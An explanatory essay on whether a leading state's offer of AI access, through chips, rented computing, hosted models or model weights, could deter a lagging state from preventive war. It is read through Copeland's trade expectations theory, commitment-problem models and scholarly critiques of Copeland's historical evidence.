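# Trade expectations theory and AI access: would a promise of access make a lagging state less likely to go to war?

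## What problem would an offer of AI access be meant to solve?

An offer of AI access is a promise by the state that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) to let a rival use its AI over a long period. In most current writing, the leading state is the United States and the lagging state is China. A government might make such an offer for profit or out of generosity, but it might also do so to make war less likely, since a lagging state that can count on access may have less reason to attack before the leading state pulls further ahead. One argument for this comes from the political scientist Dale Copeland's trade expectations theory, which holds that a state dependent on trade stays peaceful while its leaders expect the trade to last, and considers war when they expect it to be cut off. Whether the theory applies to AI depends on what kind of war the offer would have to prevent and what the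 lagging state would actually receive.

### Preventive war and the commitment problem

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because its leaders expect to be in a worse position later. It differs from a pre-emptive war, where the motive is the military advantage of striking first. Both kinds are puzzling if leaders are rational. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to agree on a settlement that reflects those odds and leaves both better off than fighting would. Fearon (1995) explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why they may fail to reach one even when neither side misjudges the other.

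Suppose two states dispute a province that yields 100 a year. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole province if they fight today, but only a 20 per cent chance from next year, when its rival's new army will be ready. War would permanently destroy a tenth of the yield. If they fight today, the declining state can expect an average of 54 a year (60 per cent of 90) and the rising state 36, so both would do better with a permanent split of 60 to 40. But from next year the rising state could expect 72 a year from a war, so it would no longer accept 40, and the declining state could get at most 28. Over ten years, the declining state can expect 540 from war today and at most 352 from waiting, even if the rising state gives it the entire yield in the first year to keep the peace.

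Both sides prefer the 60–40 split to war but cannot secure it, because nobody can make the rising state honour the deal once it is strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a state cannot bind its future conduct, so its rival does not believe a promise that both would like to rely on.

How big does the shift in power have to be? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general condition, which is that bargaining breaks down when the shift from one period to the next exceeds the surplus that the two sides save by not fighting. Write *d* for the fraction of the prize that war destroys and Δ for the rise in the growing state's chance of victory. For two states that care about the future nearly as much as the present, war follows if

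Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

In the province example, *d* is 0.1, so a rise of just over 11 percentage points would be enough, and the actual rise is 40. Speed matters as much as size, because if the same 40 points had come at one point a year, no single year's shift would have passed the threshold, and the two governments could have kept adjusting the split. If fighting destroyed half the prize, no shift could satisfy the condition, which is a reason to doubt that nuclear-armed states would fight for this motive. However, the formula counts only shares of a prize and gives no extra weight to a state's survival.

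According to Fearon, the leaders of a declining state fear the peace they will have to accept once their rival has grown, not a later invasion. His example is 1914, when German leaders feared the further growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not press too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to press, and no one could have enforced the promise. Fearon does not claim that this alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia, and the preventive motive made them more willing to take the risk that it would not.

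Fearon also argues that a rising state may avert an attack by a declining one if it can reliably transfer to it some of the sources of its new strength. He interprets the territorial compensation that European powers sometimes allowed their rivals in this way. An offer of AI access looks like a similar transfer, but some forms of access may not be reliable enough, because the leader keeps control of them, whereas a state that gains territory occupies it.

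### Why a lead in AI could create the problem

Military power usually shifts slowly, as economies grow and armies re-equip. AI could be different because it already helps to build its successors, so a small lead might compound into a large one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive very quickly by this route and give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals. Such a shift would be both large and fast, as Powell's condition requires. The lagging state would be the declining one even if its economy and AI were still growing, because decline is measured relative to the leader.

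In the extreme case, a state would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the term in nearly this sense and add the reason a rival government would fear such a lead, which is that the United States might use it to threaten that country's survival. The commitment problem would then be at its worst. Other states can normally withhold trade or military cooperation to punish a government that breaks a treaty. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, points out that they could no longer punish the holder of a decisive strategic advantage in any meaningful way, so promises made before it gained that position would depend on its goodwill.

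Nobody knows whether AI can confer such a lead. The main obstacle is nuclear retaliation. The leader would have to be confident that it could find and destroy its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop nearly every missile that survived. Patell and Guest think it not at all clear that the many technical conditions for this would hold. Rendall and colleagues report similar doubts: Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence devised them, and others think spies would soon erase any lead. Delaney is more confident, putting the chance of such a lead at more than 50 per cent for a country that develops superintelligence alone, though this is a personal judgement, not a calculation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents belief in a decisive strategic advantage as the tenet of one school of thought, and cites Leopold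 Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, for the claim that a lead of mere months could be decisive.

A government's beliefs can affect the risk of war more than the technical truth does. Leaders may act on a mistaken belief that a decisive strategic advantage is likely, and Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Uncertainty can also favour peace, because a lagging state may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the leading state will gain it, or that the leading state would use it to destroy others. Patell and Guest argue that, given these doubts, the leading state would need to do less to reassure its rivals, perhaps only enough to keep them from choosing war. An offer of access might provide some of that reassurance if the lagging state had reason to believe it.

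### Four forms of access, and how the leader could end each

Some proposals for sharing the gains from AI do not involve access to it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, lists profit sharing as a separate approach, alongside sharing resources and sharing access. A lagging state that received only money would still have to find its AI elsewhere. "Access" itself covers arrangements with little in common: four forms would let a lagging state use the leader's technology, and they differ in revocability, meaning how easily, quickly and completely the leader can withdraw them.

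Chips are the specialised processors that train and run AI models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe computing power as crucial to developing and deploying AI. A state that buys chips has that power in its own data centres, while a state that rents computing runs its software on machines that belong to someone else, often in another country. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, describes a world in which a handful of rich countries have the advanced chips and legal authority over them, while the rest must rent computing power.

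A hosted model runs on servers the developer controls, and users send it questions or tasks and get back results without ever holding the model. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model itself. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a partnership of the United States and its allies to build advanced AI. He expects that member states may want their own copies of the weights, partly because running a model in several places can be faster and more efficient.

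| Form of access | What the receiver holds | How quickly the leader can withdraw it | What still works afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hardware in its own data centres | New sales at once; delivered chips not at all, unless they contain a remote off switch | The delivered chips, until they wear out |
| Rented computing | A contract, with its own data and software on another party's machines | Within hours or days | Whatever it copied out in time, if it has other machines |
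| Hosted models | An account | Within hours or days | Only past results, such as software the model has already written |
| Copies of weights | The model itself | Updates at once; existing copies not at all | The model at its present level, on chips the receiver controls |

Access to hosted models can be withdrawn quickly, even from users whom a restriction does not target. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recount that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost them without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

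Chips and weights give the receiver something it can keep, but each needs the other. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) with 2.8 trillion parameters. A state without suitable hardware could do little with a model that large. Both chips and weights also lose value with time. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of keeping up with the best models multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. A receiver cut off from new chips and new models would keep what it had but fall further behind the leader. The leader can therefore revoke even the most durable form of access in one respect, by refusing to supply the next generation.

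The leader has most reason to withhold the forms of access that it cannot take back. Weights and chips have military as well as civilian uses, and the lagging state has a commitment problem of its own, since it cannot bind itself never to use them against the state that supplied them. Fearon describes a similar problem between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939. Finland refused to cede tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, because it did not trust him to stop there once he had them. A war followed that both sides had wished to avoid.

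### Two opposed claims

The first claim is that lasting access would give the lagging state a reason to keep the peace, because it would lose that access by attacking. Falling behind would also harm it less while it could use the leader's AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) makes a related suggestion, which it labels speculative, that a neutral coalition with advanced AI might reduce the strategic consequences of falling behind in a race. Delaney goes further, arguing that rivals would find a share in the wealth from superintelligence very attractive compared with the risk of nuclear war, provided that the leader could somehow guarantee both the sharing and its own good behaviour.

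The second claim is that revocable access gives the lagging state a reason to act before it becomes too dependent on the leader to resist. If its firms and ministries build their work around the leader's models while its own developers lose customers and fall behind, a cut-off would hurt more each year, and the leader could demand more in return for not imposing one. A government that saw this coming might prefer a confrontation while it could still manage without the leader's AI. Woodward and Rogoyski support the first half of this reasoning. They regard dependence on foreign-controlled models as a serious danger to national security that grows as the models improve. But they want dependent states to respond peacefully, by negotiating guarantees of access, running models on their own soil and keeping open-weight models in reserve. Anyone who makes the second claim has to explain why a lagging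 state would go to war instead of hedging in these ways.

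## How does trade expectations theory explain war?

The disagreement about AI access resembles an older one about trade. In international relations, liberals hold that trade keeps states at peace because war would interrupt it. Realists hold that relying on foreign supplies makes a state vulnerable, so it may fight to secure them. Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996) that either side can be right, depending on whether leaders expect trade to continue. He developed the argument in a 2015 book of the same name.

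### Trade as a restraint and as a weakness

Liberals argue that trade discourages war by raising its opportunity cost, meaning what a state gives up by fighting. A country that can buy oil and sell machinery abroad has no need to conquer oilfields or markets, and it would lose suppliers and customers if it went to war. The British politician Richard Cobden popularised this view in the 1850s. Norman Angell repeated it in *The Great Illusion* shortly before the First World War, and the political scientist Richard Rosecrance updated it for the nuclear age in 1986. Liberals usually trace the wars that happen anyway to causes inside the state, such as nationalism, social unrest or leaders who wrongly believe that conquest is still worthwhile, which they think trade can restrain but does not create.

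Realists such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer start from the fact that no world government can force a supplier to keep selling. Oil may be a small part of a country's import bill, but most modern economies would collapse without it. Snyder (2016), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, summarises the realist view that interdependence is simply vulnerability, which a state may try to escape by seizing what it needs to be self-sufficient.

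Liberals expect the more dependent of two trading partners to be more careful because it would lose more if relations broke down, while realists expect it to be more likely to attack.

Neither the liberal nor the realist view fits both world wars. European trade reached record levels before 1914, when liberals would have expected it to discourage war. But trade had been high for thirty years, so dependence alone cannot explain why war came when it did. In the 1930s Germany and Japan relied heavily on imported raw materials, as realists would expect of aggressors, but they had relied on them even more in the 1920s, when they kept the peace. Copeland concluded that the current level of trade is not enough to explain war, because leaders choose between peace and war based on what they expect to happen.

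### What a dependent state gains and risks

Copeland's numerical example has two states, X and Y. Each begins with a gross domestic product (GDP) of 100 units and no trade. When they open trade, Y specialises in what it does best and imports the rest, and its GDP grows to 110. As it specialises, Y gives up some kinds of production and builds factories and transport systems that need imported fuel and materials. If X then stops trading, Y's GDP falls to 85, below the original 100, while Y struggles to adapt.

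Y's dependence is therefore 25 units, the 10 it gained from trade plus the 15 it would fall below its pre-trade level after a cut-off. Copeland thinks that realists count only the 15 and liberals only the 10. Rosecrance, for instance, treated the loss of foreign energy as little different from losing a choice of fashions or cars. Copeland gives figures for X in his reply to critics in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, a published discussion of his book. Trade lifts X to 107 and a cut-off would leave it at 95, so its dependence is 12.

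In these figures, Y is slightly ahead of X with open trade, at 110 to 107, but well behind after a cut-off, at 85 to 95. The state that gains more from trade is usually also the one a cut-off would hurt more, so Y has to accept vulnerability to grow.

How much the relationship is worth to Y depends on how likely it thinks a cut-off is. Copeland says only that the value lies somewhere between the two extremes, according to Y's estimate of the odds. A simple formula, which is an illustration and not his own, shows how this works. If *p* is the chance that trade continues, Y's expected GDP from staying in the relationship is

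110*p* + 85(1 − *p*) = 85 + 25*p*

The same reasoning gives 95 + 12*p* for X.

| Chance that trade continues | Y's expected GDP | X's expected GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 110 | 107 |
| 80% | 105 | 104.6 |
| 60% | 100 | 102.2 |
| 40% | 95 | 99.8 |
| 20% | 90 | 97.4 |
| 0% | 85 | 95 |

Dependence multiplies *p*, so the more dependent a state is, the more a change in expectations affects it. A fall of 20 percentage points in *p* lowers Y's expected value of trade by 5 units but X's by only 2.4. Copeland can therefore agree with both schools, because high dependence gives a state more reason to keep the peace while its leaders are confident that trade will continue, and more reason to consider war once they lose that confidence.

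At 60 per cent, Y expects only the 100 units it had before it traded. A government that put the odds below this from the start would have done better not to specialise. The danger arises when Y specialises while prospects look good and they then worsen, because it cannot quickly return to 100 units.

The theory also implies that leaders may be pessimistic while trade is booming if they have reason to think that a partner is preparing to restrict it. They may also be optimistic when there is hardly any trade, if they expect it to grow. Copeland partly attributes the easing of US-Soviet tension in the early 1970s to such optimism.

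Falling expectations lower the value of peace, which can give Y a motive for preventive war even if Y expects to gain nothing by fighting. But we cannot tell from the formula how low *p* must fall before this happens, because that depends on what Y expects from a war. Hu (2021), in *贸易预期与大国冲突前景* ("Trade Expectations and the Prospects of Great-Power Conflict"), criticises Copeland for this gap. Copeland describes leaders as optimistic or pessimistic but sets no consistent standard for how much pessimism leads to conflict.

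Copeland makes several strong assumptions to reach these conclusions. He assumes that leaders care only about their state's security and value GDP because it supports military power. He also assumes that they reason well from the information they have, neither seek nor avoid risk, give future losses the same weight as present ones, and decide without pressure from domestic groups. He focuses on Y, the more dependent state, because changes in trade prospects affect its choices most.

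### Why a trading partner might stop trading

Y's estimate of *p* is a judgement about what X will be willing and able to do. Hu sets out the six factors that Copeland thinks can change this:

1. X suspects that Y has designs on another great power. Copeland believes that this is why the United States kept its oil embargo on Japan in 1941, when it feared a Japanese attack on the Soviet Union.
2. A small state falls into turmoil and X feels obliged to intervene.
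3. Another great power has designs on a small state, which forces X to act.
4. X becomes afraid of Y's overall economic growth.
5. X runs out of important raw materials and has to compete for control of supplies elsewhere.
6. X's legislature obstructs the economic policy of its government. Copeland's example is the US Congress, which undermined Soviet hopes of more trade between 1972 and 1974.

Y can do something about a few of these. It can stop threatening its neighbours, for example, but it cannot settle unrest in a distant country or control a foreign legislature. This affects the risk of war, because leaders are more likely to see war as the least bad choice when they believe that nothing they do will improve their prospects. X's fear of Y's growth is especially hard to ease, since trade contributes to that growth. An offer of AI access would face the same problem if it worked well enough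 to make the lagging state a stronger rival.

Trade can also break down when neither side wants it to. Copeland calls this the trade-security dilemma, after the security dilemma, in which one state arms to defend itself and frightens another into arming too. Suppose Y puts the chance of continued trade at 90 per cent, which makes the relationship worth 107.5. Y builds a naval base to protect the route its oil tankers take. X sees the base as preparation for aggression and restricts its fuel exports. Y now puts the chance at 50 per cent, which makes the relationship worth 97.5, less than Y had before it traded at all. Y therefore looks for supplies it can control by force, which seems to confirm X's suspicion and leads to further restrictions, in what is called a trade-security spiral.

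According to Copeland, great powers often trade peacefully for decades because leaders who understand the danger have a reason to be moderate. Y avoids provoking X so that X will keep trading, and X keeps trading so that Y will not come to expect a cut-off. Y judges its economic future partly by X's trade policy, and X judges whether Y is hostile partly by Y's foreign policy.

These signals have limits, because a government that is sincere today may change its mind or lose office. A review by the Independent Institute describes how Copeland later extended the theory to cover this. Y considers whether X's leaders are rational and mainly want security, and tries to foresee how this will change. A promise from a trusted government may therefore have little effect on *p* if Y expects a less friendly one to replace it.

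### Why a stronger state might hold back a weaker one

In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) criticize Copeland for not tracing expectations to objective features of the international system. If expectations decide between peace and war, they argue, a theory should explain why leaders have optimistic or pessimistic expectations. They use a mathematical model to explain why a strong state might restrict a weaker one's growth even though doing so leaves the two poorer overall.

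In the model, one state is the hegemon and the other is the challenger. The challenger needs resources from abroad, and the hegemon can affect how much the challenger pays for them. The challenger first decides how much to invest. Once the investment produces income, the hegemon proposes how to divide it, using tools such as tariffs and sanctions to claim a share. The challenger can accept or fight. Even if the challenger accepts, the hegemon may then take more. If they fight, the winner takes the present income and keeps everything that its own investments produce later.

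Economists call this a hold-up problem. One party invests less than it should because, once it has spent the money, the other can demand a share of the return. In the model, the hegemon offers the challenger just enough to make peace as good as war. A challenger with a 30 per cent chance of winning a war therefore expects to keep only 30 per cent of any extra income it creates, although it pays the full cost of creating it.

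As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that an investment of *I* produces an income of 20√*I*. A state that could keep all the income would invest 100 and produce 200, leaving 100 after its costs. A challenger with a 30 per cent chance of winning a war, which expects to keep the same share of its income in peace, would invest only 9 and produce 60. That leaves 51 for the two states together, so peace wastes 49. If the challenger's chance of winning were 60 per cent, it would invest 36 and produce 120, leaving 84, and peace would waste only 16.

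War occurs when peace would waste more than war would cost. In a two-period version of the model with no discounting of the future, if war cost 20 in total, it would occur with the weaker challenger, where peace wastes 49, but not with the stronger one.

In the models by Fearon and Powell, a rising state always prefers to wait. The prize has a fixed size in these models, so war can only shrink it. Monteiro and Debs let its size depend on how much the challenger invests, so a bad peace can shrink it too. A weak state may then choose war even though its power is growing and its chances of victory are poor, which reverses the conclusion of Fearon and Powell's models. Monteiro and Debs emphasise how unequal the two states are, whereas Copeland emphasises the fear of decline.

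The hegemon could avoid all this if it could promise to leave the challenger's income alone, but such a promise is hard to believe. A richer challenger would be stronger militarily and could demand a larger share later, so the hegemon would be tempted to take more now and keep the challenger weak. Monteiro and Debs call this the hegemon's economic commitment problem. They show that when the two states deal with each other indefinitely, a peace with full investment is possible only if the hegemon's interference would have little effect on the military balance.

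The problem can be less severe if the challenger has a large sphere of influence, because this gives it resources that the hegemon cannot easily touch. International institutions such as the World Trade Organization can also help by giving the hegemon more to lose if it singles out one country. But Monteiro and Debs accept that an institution would make matters worse if it helped the hegemon organise others to exclude a rival.

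The model gives Y's leaders a better basis for estimating *p* than X's assurances. They can ask what X would gain by restricting them, how much Y's growth would threaten X, and what X would lose by breaking its word. A lagging state could ask the same questions about an offer of AI access.

The model assumes that both states know the costs of war and the odds of victory, so it leaves out the misunderstandings that drive Copeland's spiral. Like Powell's condition, it also gives little reason to expect war between nuclear powers, since in the example above peace can never waste more than 100. In 2018 Monteiro and Debs judged that economic relations between the United States and China would favour peace as long as restricting China's access to markets would be very costly for Washington.

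### Time, and recovery after a cut-off

Patrick Shea, a reviewer in the roundtable, asks how far ahead leaders are supposed to look. Because Copeland assumes that they do not discount the future, a cut-off expected in a century should worry them as much as one expected next year. Real governments are unlikely to think this way. If leaders discounted the future by 10 per cent a year, a loss of 25 units in ten years would count for less than 10 today.

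Copeland replies that any theory needs simple assumptions to isolate the effect of its main causes, and that historians can relax them when studying a particular case. For example, leaders with short time horizons might rush into a preventive war that more patient ones would have postponed. This is a fair defence of the theory's logic, but the theory still gives little indication of when a fall in expectations would lead to war.

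Shea also doubts that a cut-off is as harmful as Copeland suggests, because Y could rebuild the industries it had abandoned and eventually return to 100. Copeland answers that security depends on relative power. If Y needs five years to get back to 100, and X and two neighbours have meanwhile grown to 120, 130 and 115, Y will be the weakest of the four.

The answer is right in principle, but Copeland's example uses figures that favour it. The cut-off also reduces X to 95, so X would have to grow by nearly 5 per cent a year to reach 120 in five years. If it grew by 2 per cent a year, it would reach only about 105, and the gap between X and Y would be much smaller. The size of the danger therefore depends on how much the cut-off hurts X and how fast Y can adapt, and a state that can find substitutes quickly has less reason to fight.

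Shea also asks why a state would wait until its partner had already stopped trading. If leaders act on expectations, they should attack before the cut-off. Copeland answers that leaders know how dangerous a spiral can be, so they try diplomacy first. In his reading of 1941, Japan tried three times to negotiate an end to American sanctions before it decided on war. On this account, a cut-off does not settle Y's expectations, because Y may still hope that trade will resume.

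### Does the theory add anything to the liberal argument?

Benjamin Fordham, the most critical of the reviewers, thinks Copeland has improved a liberal theory and labelled it realist. The opportunity cost of going to war is the future trade a state gives up. Scholars have often used current trade to measure this cost because it is easy to observe, but they never meant that only current trade matters. On this view, Copeland has merely stated the cost correctly.

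Copeland answers that most liberals assume today's trade will continue as long as both sides benefit, and that they overlook the costs of adjusting to a cut-off. In the example, if Y could always go back to 100, the value of staying in the relationship would be 100 + 10*p*, which never falls below 100. Trade might then fail to prevent a war, but it could not help cause one. If Y can fall to 85, however, having traded can leave it worse off than if it had stayed self-sufficient, and fear of that outcome can be a motive for war.

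A liberal could also include the adjustment costs, and Fordham notes that some liberal scholars already treat trade as a possible cause of conflict. The label hardly matters, as both men say. It matters more whether a poor outlook for trade can push a peaceful government into war or only removes a restraint on a state that already wants to fight. If it only removes a restraint, an offer of lasting trade would do little to change what an aggressive government wants, though it would still give that government something to lose.

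Fordham has a stronger case on domestic politics. Firms and their workers receive most of the gains from trade, so a theory has to explain how those gains influence a government. The influence might run through tax revenue, military industry or the votes of exporters, and each would affect policy differently. Copeland avoids the question by assuming that leaders think only about national security. He accepts that domestic quarrels in X may make it an unreliable partner, but he expects Y's leaders to respond to X and not to pressure at home. He treats this as an empirical claim, and says that the 40 periods of great-power history he examined support it.

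### Military power, and why X would trade at all

According to Richard Maass, another reviewer in the roundtable, economic prospects matter in Copeland's theory only because they affect military power. Copeland says much less about the other things that shape a government's sense of security, such as its rival's weapons, so a reader cannot tell how much weight to give trade expectations relative to them. Maass also doubts that the trade-security dilemma is separate from the military one, since in both cases X is frightened by Y projecting power abroad.

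Copeland would not dispute the basic point, since he assumes that leaders value wealth for the power it brings. But this limits what trade can achieve, because if Y feared X's growing military strength for reasons unrelated to trade, a high value of *p* would not remove that fear.

Maass's other objection concerns X. In Copeland's account, X lets Y gain more from trade because Y's dependence gives X the leverage to make Y behave by threatening to cut off trade. But trade also makes Y stronger and better able to resist such threats. To protect its position, X would eventually have to use its leverage to take back what Y had gained. Maass asks why a rational X would begin such a relationship, and why Copeland treats Y as the likely source of war when X has a reason to start the confrontation. Fordham similarly notes that the less dependent state may use its leverage to demand concessions, which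 can lead to war.

Copeland replies that refusing to trade is dangerous too. Trade can get Y to cooperate and give it a reason not to attack, which he regards as a large benefit to X's security. He cites American trade with China from 1985 to 2010. Y's growth may also slow on its own, so Y might never overtake X. Meanwhile, X benefits from a reputation as a reliable partner. Copeland adds that he never claimed X would necessarily cut Y off, only that Y might fear it.

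This explains why X might start trading, but not why Y should expect the trade to continue. If X trades to keep the peace, it will keep trading only while peace seems worth the harm that Y's growth does to X, and that harm increases as Y catches up. A leading state's offer of AI access would have the same weakness if it were made to keep the peace. The lagging state would have to ask why the leader would continue to provide access once that access had made the lagging state more powerful.

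## How well does the evidence support the theory?

Copeland tested his theory mainly with archival records of what leaders wrote and said to one another as each crisis approached, because trade statistics do not show what a government expected. Other scholars have used statistics on thousands of pairs of countries, which cover many more cases but do not measure expectations directly. The archival evidence supports Copeland's theory over the liberal one, but some of the statistical results favour the liberal theory.

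### Forty periods of crisis and war

Copeland divided the great-power conflicts of 1790 to 1991 into 40 periods, aiming to cover essentially every crisis and war between great powers. Hu explains that Copeland starts a new period when the dispute involves different great powers, moves to another region or concerns a largely separate event. Each period includes the build-up of tension as well as the outbreak of conflict. The wars of 1803 to 1815 form one period because Napoleon's ambition to dominate Europe was behind them all. The years 1943 to 1945 contain two because the United States and the Soviet Union were quarrelling over Iranian oil and, separately, over the future of Europe.

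He left out smaller states because great powers limit what those states can do. He also chose an era he expected to suit his liberal opponents, since it came after the age when governments openly treated trade as a contest for power. For each period, he asked whether economic interdependence had helped cause the crisis (or, in a few periods, the easing of a rivalry). If it had, he asked which theory best explained the leaders' decisions.

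He concluded that interdependence played an important part in 30 of the 40 periods.

| Theory | Periods that support it | Share of the 30 periods where interdependence mattered | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade expectations | 26 | 86.7% | 65% |
| Realism | 11 | 36.7% | 27.5% |
| Liberalism | 3 | 10% | 7.5% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a period can support more than one theory. By Hu's count, trade expectations theory alone is enough to explain 14 of the 30 periods. Copeland counts the Napoleonic Wars, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Germany's decision for war in 1914 and every US-Soviet period after 1950 among the theory's successes. He credits realism with explaining Japan's war against China in 1894–95 and Germany's part in starting the Second World War. He credits liberalism with explaining three periods, including the late 1920s, when Japan held back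 in Manchuria.

### The missing years of peace

The figure of 86.7 per cent is a share of crises, so it leaves out every occasion when leaders lost confidence in their state's trade and no crisis followed. It therefore does not show that such a loss of confidence usually leads to war. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 26 of Copeland's successes were crises that followed a fall in expectations. He would have counted 26 successes whether leaders had become equally pessimistic on ten other occasions or on 200, but pessimism would have led to a crisis 72 per cent of the time in the first case and less than 12 per cent in the second.

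Fordham pointed out in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues that a study of crises leaves out relationships that stayed peaceful. His example is Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96, when the two countries had little or no military conflict. If the cost of losing trade helped to keep that peace, a study of crises will understate how often trade helps to prevent conflict.

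The economists Massimo Morelli and Tommaso Sonno think the omission is especially unfair to liberals. In *On Economic Interdependence and War* (2017), they point out that when two states with close economic ties fight, something else must have outweighed the cost of losing trade, so liberalism will seem to have failed. Its successes will mostly be crises that never happened. Liberalism's score of three out of 30 is therefore weak evidence of how often trade prevents war.

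The political scientist Erik Gartzke takes the objection further in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War* (2017), arguing that trade may stop states from becoming rivals in the first place, which a study of rivals cannot detect. He gives the example of Western countries since 1945, whose common interests have made war among them almost unthinkable. Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?* suggests that why the great powers stayed at peace from 1871 to 1914 is at least as interesting a question as why that peace ended, since economic ties gave governments strong reasons to avoid war through several severe crises.

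In his defence, Copeland says that he also studies the years before each crisis, to check whether war planning, tension and the likelihood of war rose as trade prospects worsened. This is a strength, because it lets him compare the same government in better and worse times. But Fordham replies that all these quieter years ended in a crisis, so they are not a fair sample of peace. Copeland also says that he included some marginal cases that count against him, such as the Belgian crisis of 1830. That answers the suspicion that he picked convenient crises, but his sample still leaves out relationships that never reached a crisis.

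### Disputed cases

Percentages based on 40 periods also depend on which periods are included. Fordham complains that Copeland never defines a great power. China counts as one in the Opium War of 1839–42 and in its conflicts with Japan, but not in the Korean War, which appears only as a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union. Copeland replies that he would drop the two Sino-Japanese wars, since neither supports his theory. Dropping them would raise his success rate across all periods from 65 to 68 per cent.

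Fordham also asks why the Cold War makes up 11 periods when the Napoleonic Wars make up only one. Copeland says he kept the Napoleonic Wars together partly to avoid giving himself extra successes. He could have combined some of the later Cold War periods for the same reason, since all of them support his theory. But this would not change the result much. If the six periods from 1950 onwards were counted as one, his theory would still fit 21 of the 25 periods in which interdependence mattered (84 per cent), and 60 per cent of all periods.

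Copeland's judgements within each period matter more. Fordham notes that Copeland covers some wars in only a few sentences and gives no explicit rules for deciding which cause was primary. Copeland replies that most of his short accounts concern the ten periods in which trade played little part, where he accepted the consensus of historians. This is reasonable, but the other 30 periods still depend on his own reading of the evidence, and he had no fixed standard for how pessimistic leaders had to be.

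Documents can also mislead by what they leave out. Copeland found that leaders seldom talked about domestic pressure when they decided on war, and concluded that it was seldom the main cause. Fordham objects that domestic politics also determines who makes the decision. In Japan, for example, assassinations helped remove moderates before 1941, so the men who remained may have had no need to discuss the pressures that had already shaped the group. Copeland replies that these men still disagreed about war with the United States, and that those who wanted a deal prevailed for most of 1941.

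Jack Snyder's *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* challenges Copeland's interpretations of the First World War and the Russo-Japanese War, which none of the three reviewers in the roundtable directly challenged. Drawing on Snyder, Hu points out that Britain was not restricting German trade before 1914. Britain was Germany's largest trading partner, and Germany's trade surplus with it was growing. Without its own provocations, Germany should have had good prospects. Hu blames the war on nationalism and a powerful, warlike army inside Germany. Hu also follows Snyder on the Russo-Japanese War, finding no evidence that Russia expected enough from trade in Manchuria and Korea to justify a war that would endanger its position in Europe.

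Copeland argues that although Germany's trade was high, its leaders had good reason between 1900 and 1914 to think that other countries were preparing to shut them out. This explanation is consistent with his theory but makes it harder to test, because trade figures alone can never disprove it and the test depends on how historians interpret the documents.

Snyder judges Copeland's book favourably overall, praising its theory and historical research. But he thinks considerable evidence supports both the liberal and the realist view, and that Copeland leaves open important questions about how to test his own theory.

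### What can stand in for expectations?

Patrick Shea argued in the roundtable that a statistical test of the theory needs a measure of expected trade, which none of the studies Copeland cites contains. Copeland agrees that an accurate measure is impossible. Economists can survey consumers about their confidence, but most of the leaders who made these decisions are dead, and current leaders would refuse to be interviewed. He therefore regards historical documents as the best evidence of what leaders expected, and uses the statistical studies only as a first check. Those studies use proxies, which are measurable things that should change with expectations.

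Patrick McDonald used tariffs as a proxy for trade expectations in a 2009 study. A state whose goods face high tariffs has reason to expect worse to come, as Japan did after the United States raised its tariffs in 1930. McDonald found that low trade barriers and a small share of state-owned firms are associated with peace. Michael Mousseau used another proxy, how "contract-intensive" an economy is, or roughly how much its business depends on enforceable contracts. Copeland thinks such economies can more convincingly signal that they will keep trading.

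Trade expectations theory predicts both findings, but so do other theories. McDonald's own explanation, as Morelli and Sonno report it, is that a government with low tariffs and few state firms lacks the money for war and faces opposition from private business. That explanation does not depend on leaders' expectations. Hostility may also cause tariffs, since governments tend to restrict trade with countries they already expect to fight. Gartzke gives the example of American efforts to stop Western merchants from trading with the Soviet Union, and criticises Copeland for dismissing this possibility too easily.

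Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco found that the effect of trade on conflict depends on whether the states are democracies. A supporter of Copeland's theory could say that democracies trust each other to keep trading, but Shea warns that trade and democracy are too closely linked to separate in this way. Copeland disagrees, noting that democracies heavily restricted each other's trade in the late nineteenth century and the 1930s without going to war.

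### Does more trade mean less conflict?

Scholars disagree about whether trade itself makes conflict more or less likely. In studies from 1997 to 2001, John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that states that trade more with each other have fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri found no such benefit, and in several of her tests more trade was associated with a higher risk of conflict. Morelli and Sonno attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in how the two sides measured interdependence.

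Oneal and Russett measured a country's dependence on a trading partner by dividing its trade with that partner by its GDP, while Barbieri divided it by the country's total trade. Suppose one country has a GDP of 1,000 and total trade of 100, including 40 with a single partner. Another has the same GDP but total trade of 800, including 80 with the same partner. The second country depends on the partner more by Oneal and Russett's measure (8 per cent against 4), but the first depends on it far more by Barbieri's (40 per cent against 10).

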